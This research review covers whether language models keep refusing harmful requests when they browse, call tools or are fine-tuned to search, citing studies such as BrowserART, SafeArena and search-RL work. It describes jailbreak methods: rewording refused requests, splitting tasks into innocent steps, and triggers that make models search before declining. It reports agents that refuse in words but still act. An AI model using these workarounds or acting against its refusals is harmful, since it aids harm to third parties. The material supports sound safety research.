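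Filtering does not always leave much of a gap in a model's knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut. Casper and colleagues contrast this result with filtering's successes in other studies and suggest that its effect may depend on the details of how a developer does it. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

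Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using hazardous information it retrieves, which can be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a specialist database only when serving trusted users.

### What a model adds to a search engine

Anyone can already search the web for dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues therefore note of their own result that a model with a search tool is likely to offer limited extra help to an attacker who could use the tool directly. For example, a person with the abstract could also answer their open-book questions.

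The objection holds up well for single facts, but it is weaker when the hard part is knowing what to look for, judging which sources to trust and fitting them together. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. They expected the largest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Boaz Barak of OpenAI discussed the objection when the company released the agent, in remarks quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*.

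The best way to test the objection is to give one group of people the internet and another group a model. Anthropic did this for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders checked the protocols for 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would make the procedure fail.

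Twelve people who used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and nobody in any of the three groups produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it worked on its own as an agent.

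This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that a model is no more useful than a search engine. The groups were small, though, so differences between individual models are weaker evidence. A group using Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor, but the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview had search tools throughout, so the trial shows how much a model with search helps a person who already has internet access, but not how much of that help depended on the model's own searching.

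Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists said the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

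The specialists mainly criticised the model's judgement. It preferred complicated plans to simple ones, stated speculation as confidently as established procedure, and elaborated flawed ideas without challenging them. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and the graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. Someone with a perfect written protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult even for experts.

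Two months later, Anthropic answered the objection when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It warned that models of this class could give malicious users information or advice that they could not have obtained from other sources, such as internet search engines.

### How far models have passed the 2025 ceiling

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 because o3 was among the strongest models of its time and still rated below High. Leading models have since far surpassed it. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every human expert on its fixed sets of biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

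The change in cybersecurity is even larger. In July 2025, none of the OpenAI models tested could break through a simulated network modelled on a small online shop, even when given a rough plan. By September 2026, OpenAI (2026) had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in its system card.

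These are hosted models, and in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first. But O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by only six to twelve months. If that gap has roughly held, an adversary repeating the gpt-oss experiment in late 2026 could start from a model much more capable than o3. One candidate is Kimi K3, which already browses about as well as the best hosted models.

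The finding that browsing rarely helped with hacking may not apply to these models. The model tested often failed because it used its time and tools badly. A more capable agent might make better use of what it finds online, or its training might already cover enough that it needs the web less.

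## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse in a browser?

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat often doesn't refuse them in a browser, even though its weights are the same. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), Kumar, Lau and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of a set of harmful tasks in chat and 74% of the matching tasks as a browser agent. Some leading models from 2026 refuse more consistently, but others still take harmful actions in a browser that they would refuse to help with in chat. Reading web pages can also make a model less likely to refuse, mainly when the pages are about the subject of the harmful request.

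### The same requests in chat and in a browser

Kumar and colleagues' test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful browser tasks, each paired with a similarly worded chat request. In 47 of the tasks, the agent is asked to write something harmful and send or post it. In the other 53, it is asked to do harm through a series of clicks and page visits, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. In one pair, the chat model is asked to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser agent is asked to write such an email to a particular address. For 77 of the tasks, the team built 40 imitation websites, including copies of Gmail and Twitter, so that the agents couldn't harm real people.

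The team ran eight models in OpenHands, open-source software that shows the model a text outline of each page. The attack success rate in this test is the percentage of harmful tasks that a model attempts, whether or not it succeeds. The table gives the browser agents' rates on the original requests and after people reworded the requests that the agents refused.

| Model | Direct request | With rewording |
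|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 24 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 70 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 73 |

The move from chat to browser affected GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo most, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 least. Some agents wrote an apology and then carried on with the task. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that it couldn't assist with a request about smuggling cash, then did the search anyway. A test that only checked for apologies would count this as a refusal.

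The comparison may overstate the change somewhat. Some of the harms, such as repeatedly clicking on an advert to defraud the advertiser, hardly exist in chat, where a model can only describe them. A chat model may also reply that it has no browser. This reply does no harm but isn't an objection to the request, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a non-refusal.

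BrowserART measures whether agents attempt harmful tasks, and *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) also measures whether they complete them. It pairs each of 250 harmful tasks with a harmless one that takes similar steps, and runs them on working copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting service and a shop-management system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64.0% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 31.4%, GPT-4o mini 30.0%, Llama 3.2 90B 11.4% and Qwen2-VL-72B 0.7%. Human reviewers found that Claude had usually started on a task before refusing it. Of the tasks they reviewed, it refused 18.8% immediately and another 45.1% partway through.

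In SafeArena, GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks according to automatic checks of the websites, or 34.7% according to an AI grader. It completed only 34.4% of the harmless tasks on the automatic checks, so it failed many of the harmful ones for lack of skill. To allow for this, Tur and colleagues took only the harmless tasks that each agent could complete and counted how often it did not complete the harmful version. The rate was 55.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 31.7% for GPT-4o and 21.5% for Qwen2-VL-72B. SafeArena has no chat version, so it cannot show how much the browser changed the agents' behaviour.

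### Refusals in newer models

Developers have long since replaced most of these models. Several tests from 2026 cover newer ones, but most of these tests give the model software tools to call, such as one that makes a payment or one that opens a patient's record, instead of a browser.

The results vary widely between developers. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) counts cases where a model refuses in its text but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 text refusals, or 79%, compared with 7% for a Claude model. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the Claude model's rate to 1%, but the six models tested still produced 219 such cases in total.

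In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools. For each model, they calculated the percentage of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Counting only those requests keeps a model's refusal rate in chat from affecting the result. The percentage ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

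A model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict what it did with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B both refused about 75% of the requests in chat, but when given tools, Llama made unsafe calls on only 23% of the requests it had refused, compared with 63% for Qwen. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models a lot, cutting Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's fell only from 63% to 39%. The tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, so some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording.

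Newer models also differ in how consistently they maintain a refusal during a long task. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of the runs that contained a harmful request and later reversed 8% of those refusals. GPT-4o initially refused in 57% and later reversed more than a quarter of its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reversed 10% or fewer, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 47% and Mistral Large 3 reversed 60%.

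The gap between refusals in chat and in a browser has therefore narrowed for some leading models, but it persists in many others, including small open-weight models that anyone can connect to a browser. These tests don't repeat BrowserART's comparison of the two settings, so they measure only indirectly how much the gap has narrowed in the best models.

### How retrieved pages weaken refusals

Web access can affect a model's refusals even if the model never clicks or types anything. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested each of five small models (GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models of 3 to 7 billion parameters) without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia, and with retrieval from the open web. Without retrieval, the models refused an average of 84% of harmful requests from SafeArena. They refused 63% with Wikipedia and 60% or 61% with the web,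 depending on the agent software.

On these averages, nearly all of the decline in safety came with access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining as access broadens. In a closer look at one Llama model, retrieving a single document produced most of the effect, and retrieving more documents or searching more accurately made little difference. Telling the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns raised their refusal rates to between 70% and 75%.

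This experiment gave the agents both retrieved text and new instructions to search and answer. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated the two changes. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What happens before the answer | Average harm score |
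|---|---|
| The model receives only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| The prompt includes the text of a relevant page | 2.47 |
| The model fetches a relevant page in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |
| The model fetches a relevant page as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The model fetches an irrelevant page as part of the harmful request | 1.72 |

Most of the 0.86-point increase came from reading a relevant page, since pasting its text into the prompt raised the score by 0.67 points. Having the model fetch the page added a little more. Nawal and colleagues attribute part of this to "commitment bias", where a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards. Moving the fetch to an earlier turn reduced the score by 0.22 points. Adding an unrelated harmless turn at the start reduced it by only about a third as much, so the extra turn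 alone doesn't explain the drop. With no page, 28.7% of answers scored 3 or more, compared with 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page for the request.

Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. A page about evacuating a building, for example, led Qwen2.5-14B to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so they must have come from the model's training. When the team masked the words specific to the subject, the model refused again. The page makes the model more likely to share knowledge it already has, which is a different problem from a model looking up facts that its developer removed.

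The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Pages opposing the harm raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61. In the main experiment, the team told the model which page to open. When 11 models could choose whether to retrieve anything, only six did so for more than about a quarter of the harmful requests, so a refusal before the search may prevent some of the harm. Filtering the answers reduced the share scoring 3 or more to 5.1% with a fetched page and 3.6% without one, but between 21% and 25% of the filter's decisions on harmless material were false alarms.

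Yu and colleagues found that the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text hardly mattered, whereas Nawal and colleagues found that its relevance mattered a lot. The two results are probably compatible, because a search based on a harmful request tends to return pages about that subject, and Yu and colleagues did not deliberately supply irrelevant ones. They also measured search accuracy on a separate set of fact-checking questions.

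### Why refusals weaken

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap in refusals between chat and browser. The experiments largely rule out text length as the main cause. They support several other explanations, whose importance probably varies by setting.

An agent may read thousands of words of page text along with a request, which could distract it from the harm in the request. Kumar and colleagues tested this by placing a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro became more compliant. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, the irrelevant pages did not raise the harm score. However, these tests used a single block of text, while a real agent's history grows as it works.

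Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models to refuse in chat but included few examples of harmful browser tasks. The models they tested refused about as often when using simple tools as in chat, which suggested to them that refusal training covered tool calls but not browsers. Safety training can be specific to a setting in other ways. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ignored hand-written hijacking attempts in a browser but often obeyed similar ones when writing code. Neither result directly proves that safety training caused these differences, because the researchers did not have the developers' training data.

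Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, offer a more specific explanation. Software usually describes tools to a model in JSON, a structured format of labels and nested brackets. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% of the same requests as an agent. To find the cause, they looked at the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it reads. They averaged the hidden states $h$ for harmful and for harmless chat requests and took the difference, which gives a "refusal direction" $r$. Each new request then gets a refusal score $s$:

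$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A higher score means a stronger internal signal to refuse. Each figure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the score separates the two perfectly.

| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
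|---|---|---|---|
| Chat request | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat request with harmless text added to match the agent's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent request with tools in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent request with tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent request with tools in JSON, using meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Extra length barely weakened the signal, but tool descriptions in JSON weakened it considerably, even when their words were meaningless. When Pan and colleagues adjusted Llama's hidden states to cancel the format's effect, its refusal rate rose from 5.0% to 47.5%. This is good evidence that the format contributes to the problem in that model. They suggest that training on tool use may teach models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action.

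The explanation seems less complete for other models. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that has the model judge the request first, with the tools described in plain text instead of JSON. It raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same kind of check with JSON descriptions reached 45.0%, so nearly half of the gain came from asking the model to judge the request first. For GPT-5.4 mini, the JSON version worked better than the plain-text one. Gupta and colleagues also restored the refusal signal to its chat level in their five models. This prevented from 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all.

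A browser agent chooses one action at a time, and a single click rarely looks harmful. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by turning GPT-4o into a web agent one part at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each. In chat, GPT-4o clearly refused every time. Adding the user's goal to the system prompt (the software's standing instructions to the model) reduced clear refusals to 93%. They fell to 83% when the model also had to plan all its actions at once, and to 73% when it chose them one by one. Showing the model web pages and its own earlier actions reduced them to 53%.

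Each condition had only 30 runs, and the difference between planning all the actions at once and going step by step is three runs. The order in which the team added the parts may also matter, because asking for step-by-step actions had no effect until the goal was in the system prompt. On real websites, clear refusals fell to 10%, but the agent completed only 3% of the harmful tasks, compared with 33% on imitation sites. Chiang and colleagues think the real pages were too complex for the agent.

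A user can also split up the task deliberately. Tur and colleagues took 49 harmful tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and had a person present each one as a series of innocent-looking steps. The agent completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts per task. This shows that an agent may miss a goal the user hides, but it doesn't explain BrowserART's results on requests that state the harmful goal openly.

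Nawal and colleagues' comparison of relevant and irrelevant pages is the clearest evidence that page content itself can weaken refusals. This explanation fits research tasks well, because the agent searches for pages about the subject of the request. It probably explains less of the BrowserART results, because many tasks there take place on sites, such as an imitation email service, that contain little about the harmful subject until the agent writes it.

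## Does training a model to search or browse weaken its refusals?

Training a model to search or browse usually makes it more likely to carry out harmful requests, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. This is partly because its refusals weaken and partly because it can now complete harmful tasks it used to fail at. In tests on small models, researchers reversed much of the damage by including safety in the training.

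Other kinds of fine-tuning have the same side effect. In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues describe how they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on popular, harmless data sets in 2023. Both models then answered more harmful requests than before, though fewer than after training on harmful examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the choice of harmless examples also matters. But the size of the effect is hard to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless data sets, and harmfulness rose in every case. When they repeated one of these runs, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. A difference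 of a few percentage points between two models, each trained once, may therefore be due to chance.

### Imitating harmless browsing

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested for this side effect in web agents. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless examples of web navigation, then measured ordinary skill with 165 tasks on five realistic websites, including a shop and a forum. They measured harm with WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites they built. Its harmful tasks include buying illegal goods, posting offensive messages and uploading illegal files, and each can be completed in four steps or fewer. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

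| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

These percentages come from only 63 harmful tasks. After fine-tuning, Llama completed 24 more of them than before, refused 15 fewer, and failed at 9 fewer. This suggests that the drop in refusals accounts for more than half of the increase in completed tasks.

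The other two models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning. GLM refused three tasks instead of two, and Qwen refused eight instead of two. Yet GLM completed twice as many harmful tasks, and Qwen four times as many. Before fine-tuning, both models had neither completed nor refused most harmful tasks, probably because they could not operate the websites. For these models, nearly all the added harm seems to come from their new ability to operate websites.

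Qwen's success on ordinary tasks rose by only four points, but those tasks were much harder than WebDojo's, so greater skill could still explain the large increase in harm. In a separate run, the fine-tuned Qwen completed 76% of WebDojo's harmless tasks and 57% of its harmful ones.

Two features of the test make the refusal figures less certain. The software recognised refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so it may have missed refusals worded differently. The web agents' standing instructions also included "try your best not to reject user's demand". This probably lowered refusal rates both before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain the difference on its own.

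Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time training models to write and run code. Llama completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks both before and after this training, but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43.4% to 66.1%, and its refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. Improved skill is a weaker explanation for the increase in harmful tasks completed here, although the ordinary tasks took place in a simulated household and may not reflect the skills that the harmful ones required.

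Refusals also fell in models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's service. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from refusing 19.9% of harmful coding tasks to refusing 3.2%, but GPT-4o mini dropped only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

### Why the first few words matter

When the original Llama refused a WebDojo task, its reply always began with "I cannot". Training on examples of browsing teaches a model to begin with a command or a note about part of the page. Hahm and colleagues found that this training also greatly raised the probability of these openings on harmful tasks. Because each token affects the ones that follow, a model that has started to write a command is likely to finish it.

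*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply, or it may depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb. A model may also revert quickly towards its behaviour from pre-training, which involved far more data than safety training did.

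Hahm and colleagues tested the first explanation by making the fine-tuned Llama begin every reply with "I can't". It then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Without the added words, the model completed 76.2% of the harmful tasks in this test, compared with 61.9% in the main results. They report both figures for what they describe as the same kind of fine-tuned model, which is another sign that these measurements are unstable.

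They then looked for an opening that would stop harmful tasks without blocking so many harmless ones. GPT-4o proposed 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and the team scored each on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The best openings were sentences that committed the model to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. They raised the web agents' refusal rate by an average of 68 percentage points and reduced success on ordinary tasks by only 1.8%.

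Llama refused 79% of the harmful tasks when its own reply began with an optimised sentence, but only 14% when the user's request ended with one.

The added sentence probably works because fine-tuning leaves some of the model's earlier safety training intact. When the fine-tuned models were given a harmful task, their hidden states still contained a signal that distinguished harmful text from harmless text. The signal had become weak at the start of the reply, and the added sentence strengthened it there. Strengthening the signal directly was much less useful, because Llama then refused 98% of harmless tasks as well as 96% of harmful ones.

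### Reinforcement learning with search

Reinforcement learning might weaken refusals less than imitation does, because the model learns from text it wrote. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to harmless questions, it fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than after training on human answers to the same questions.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, first released in October 2025, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions with a search tool, much as in Search-R1. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama 3.2 model (3 billion), and gave them harmful requests from four public collections. Another language model scored from 0 to 100 how firmly each model refused and how harmless each of its search queries was.

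Training the models to search mostly preserved their refusals. With search limited to Wikipedia, refusal scores went from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With live web search, the trained Qwen scored 91.1, compared with 95.8 for the original. The trained models typically declined the request and then searched for something harmless. When asked about laundering money, for example, Qwen searched for the consequences of money laundering.

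A model can decline a request in words and still send harmful searches. The trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its search queries.

Yang and colleagues then used a short trigger that led the models to search before declining. In some versions a user could add it to the request, and in others the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply. With the trigger, the trained Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score fell from 92.5 to between 71.5 and 79.4. Its query safety fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 69%, and Llama's fell by up to 70%.

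These drops match the difference between the trained models' scores with and without the trigger, so they don't isolate the effect of training, although the paper describes them as relative to the original models. With the trigger, the original Qwen scored about 36 for query safety, and the trained one averaged about 30 across the four versions that came before any refusal. This rough comparison suggests that training made the queries only slightly less safe and that the trigger caused most of the drop.

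Those scores come from models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training with GRPO, another common one, made the queries even less safe. Training also changed how long the models kept searching. In one example with the trigger, the original Qwen made one safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches about different steps of money laundering.

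Larger models were vulnerable too. With the trigger, the refusal score of the trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 96.0 to 80.8 and its query safety from 51.0 to 31.5.

The scores come from an automated judge, which Yang and colleagues checked against two human raters on 100 requests. The rankings agreed well (correlations of 0.82 to 0.88), but the humans gave lower safety scores, so the judge may have been too lenient. The team ran each of its 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search tool only once, but the results all went in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. None of the tests included the filters that a company might add to a finished product.

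### Why the reward favours harmful queries

The reward in this training encouraged the model to repeat the user's request as a search query. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 points if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer and 0.2 if they didn't. Copying the key terms of a factual question is a good way to find the right passage, so training reinforced this. All the training questions were harmless, so the model never lost reward for copying a harmful request.

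Normally, the model refuses and turns to a safer subject before it writes a query, which interrupts this habit. With the trigger, the model skips that step, and the similarity in meaning between Qwen's queries and the harmful requests rose from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is the closest match. GRPO may strengthen the habit more than PPO because it gives equal credit to every token in a successful attempt, including those in a copied query.

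Yang and colleagues also found the change in the models' hidden states. They used the same basic method as Pan and colleagues did for refusals, finding a direction by taking the difference between two averages. For Qwen, these were the average hidden states at the start of harmful queries and at the start of safe queries about the same requests. To check that the direction affected behaviour, they adjusted the original Qwen's hidden states along it, which raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5. Over 200 steps of GRPO training, the models' hidden states ended up about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as they started.

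In Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with refusal. The model therefore seems to represent what to search for separately from whether to refuse, which would explain how it could keep refusing while its queries became more harmful. Even when the researchers began a reply with a refusal and then made the model search, many of its queries were harmful.

### Access and training measured separately

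Yang and colleagues' main comparison, between trained and untrained models, doesn't show how much harm comes from having a search tool at all. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both the tool and the training by testing the same models without search, with search and after search training. They trained the models on 79,168 factual questions and gave them a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on two collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB).

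| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-3B, RRB | Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-7B, RRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 31.3 | 29.8 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| Software searches on every request | 70.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 44.3 |
| Model chooses when to search | 52.7 | 39.8 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Same, after PPO training | 63.5 | 51.4 | 36.3 | 32.4 |
| Same, after GRPO training | not reported | not reported | 20.0 | 23.0 |

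Letting the models search raised the share of harmful answers by 10 to 21 percentage points, and PPO training added another 3 to 12. Search access had a larger effect than training in three of the four comparisons. In three of the four, the models gave harmful answers most often when software ran a search for every request, probably because they could not avoid the retrieved text. This fits the finding in the previous section that relevant pages weaken refusals.

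PPO training also made the 7-billion-parameter model search more often in response to harmful requests. On both collections, models gave harmful answers least often when they did not search and most often when they sent an unsafe query. This is only a correlation, since a model that is about to comply may also be more likely to search. Harmful searches can't fully explain the trained model's harmful answers, because blocking unsafe queries reduced the rate of these answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents instead reduced it only to 35.2%.

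Zhan and colleagues' GRPO results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found GRPO more damaging than PPO. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the model gave fewer harmful answers after GRPO training than it had when given search without training. The conflict may come from the penalty for drifting from the original model. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO and report using a penalty five times as strong, along with another measure, to stabilise training. If the stronger penalty did protect the model's safety, then agents trained with no drift penalty, such as Lu and colleagues' DeepDive, might lose more of their safety.

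The two teams also used different measures, requests and instructions, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Yang and colleagues averaged scores for how firmly a model refused, while Zhan and colleagues counted how many answers a judge considered unsafe. Model size may matter too. Giving Qwen2.5-14B a search tool hardly changed its share of harmful answers, from 8.8% to 7.9% on StrongREJECT and from 10.5% to 11.8% on RRB. However, Zhan and colleagues did not train that model to search.

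### Larger models and other kinds of harm

Some evidence suggests that harmless training in tool use also affects a larger model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of using tools. In a scenario testing whether an agent leaks information, the model leaked it in 15.5% of runs, compared with 4.6% before fine-tuning. This experiment measured how the model behaved when it had a conflicting goal, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse fewer harmful requests from users.

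Training for helpfulness does not always undo safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to act safely with simulated tools, and then trained them to be more helpful. Most of the tasks were legitimate requests that could go wrong. One was to increase a patient's dose of a medicine, with no amount specified. A safe agent would check the records or ask for the amount rather than guess.

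Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived with this ratio:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Each $S$ is the safety score of a model after the training named beside it. A value of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the earlier gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84.

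This result does not contradict the others. All four models behaved unsafely on these tasks before Plaut trained them, so they had little safety to lose. Plaut also trained them on pairs of better and worse attempts at a task, a different method from those used for the search agents. He could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Still, the result suggests that safety training on the actions an agent will take may last longer than safety training in chat.

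Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters. Developers of newer models may have included safety examples when training them to use tools. Further training by an outsider might change such a model less, but it could also undo safety training that the older models never had.

### Repairing refusals

A developer can train a model to search and to handle harmful requests at the same time. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into the factual questions. They rewarded safe, helpful answers to these requests, such as an explanation of the law, and penalised unsafe ones. They also gave a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one.

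For Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 0.2% and on RRB from 32.4% to 2.2%. Accuracy on factual questions stayed about the same. Without the rewards and penalties for queries, the rates were 5.8% and 8.9%, so judging the searches as well as the answers helped. The method worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests in both collections.

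Yang and colleagues developed a repair that needs no harmful examples during the search training. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the hidden state at the start of a query points towards the harmful end of the direction they had found:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reward for the answer, $\hat{h}$ is the hidden state at the start of the query, and $\hat{d}$ is the harmful direction, with both scaled to length 1. The number $\lambda$, set to 16, controls the size of the penalty. A frozen copy of the original model computes the hidden state, which adds only 0.3% to the compute used in each training step. About one in ten of Qwen's harmless training queries fell slightly on the harmful side, which was enough for the penalty to have an effect.

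After 200 steps with the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for query safety under the trigger, compared with 37.0 for the original model, and its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. A penalty based on a random direction had no such benefit. The penalty thus removed the damage from search training, but the original model was already quite unsafe under the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested the penalty with the same trigger they had used to find the problem, so an attacker who knows about the penalty might find a way around it.

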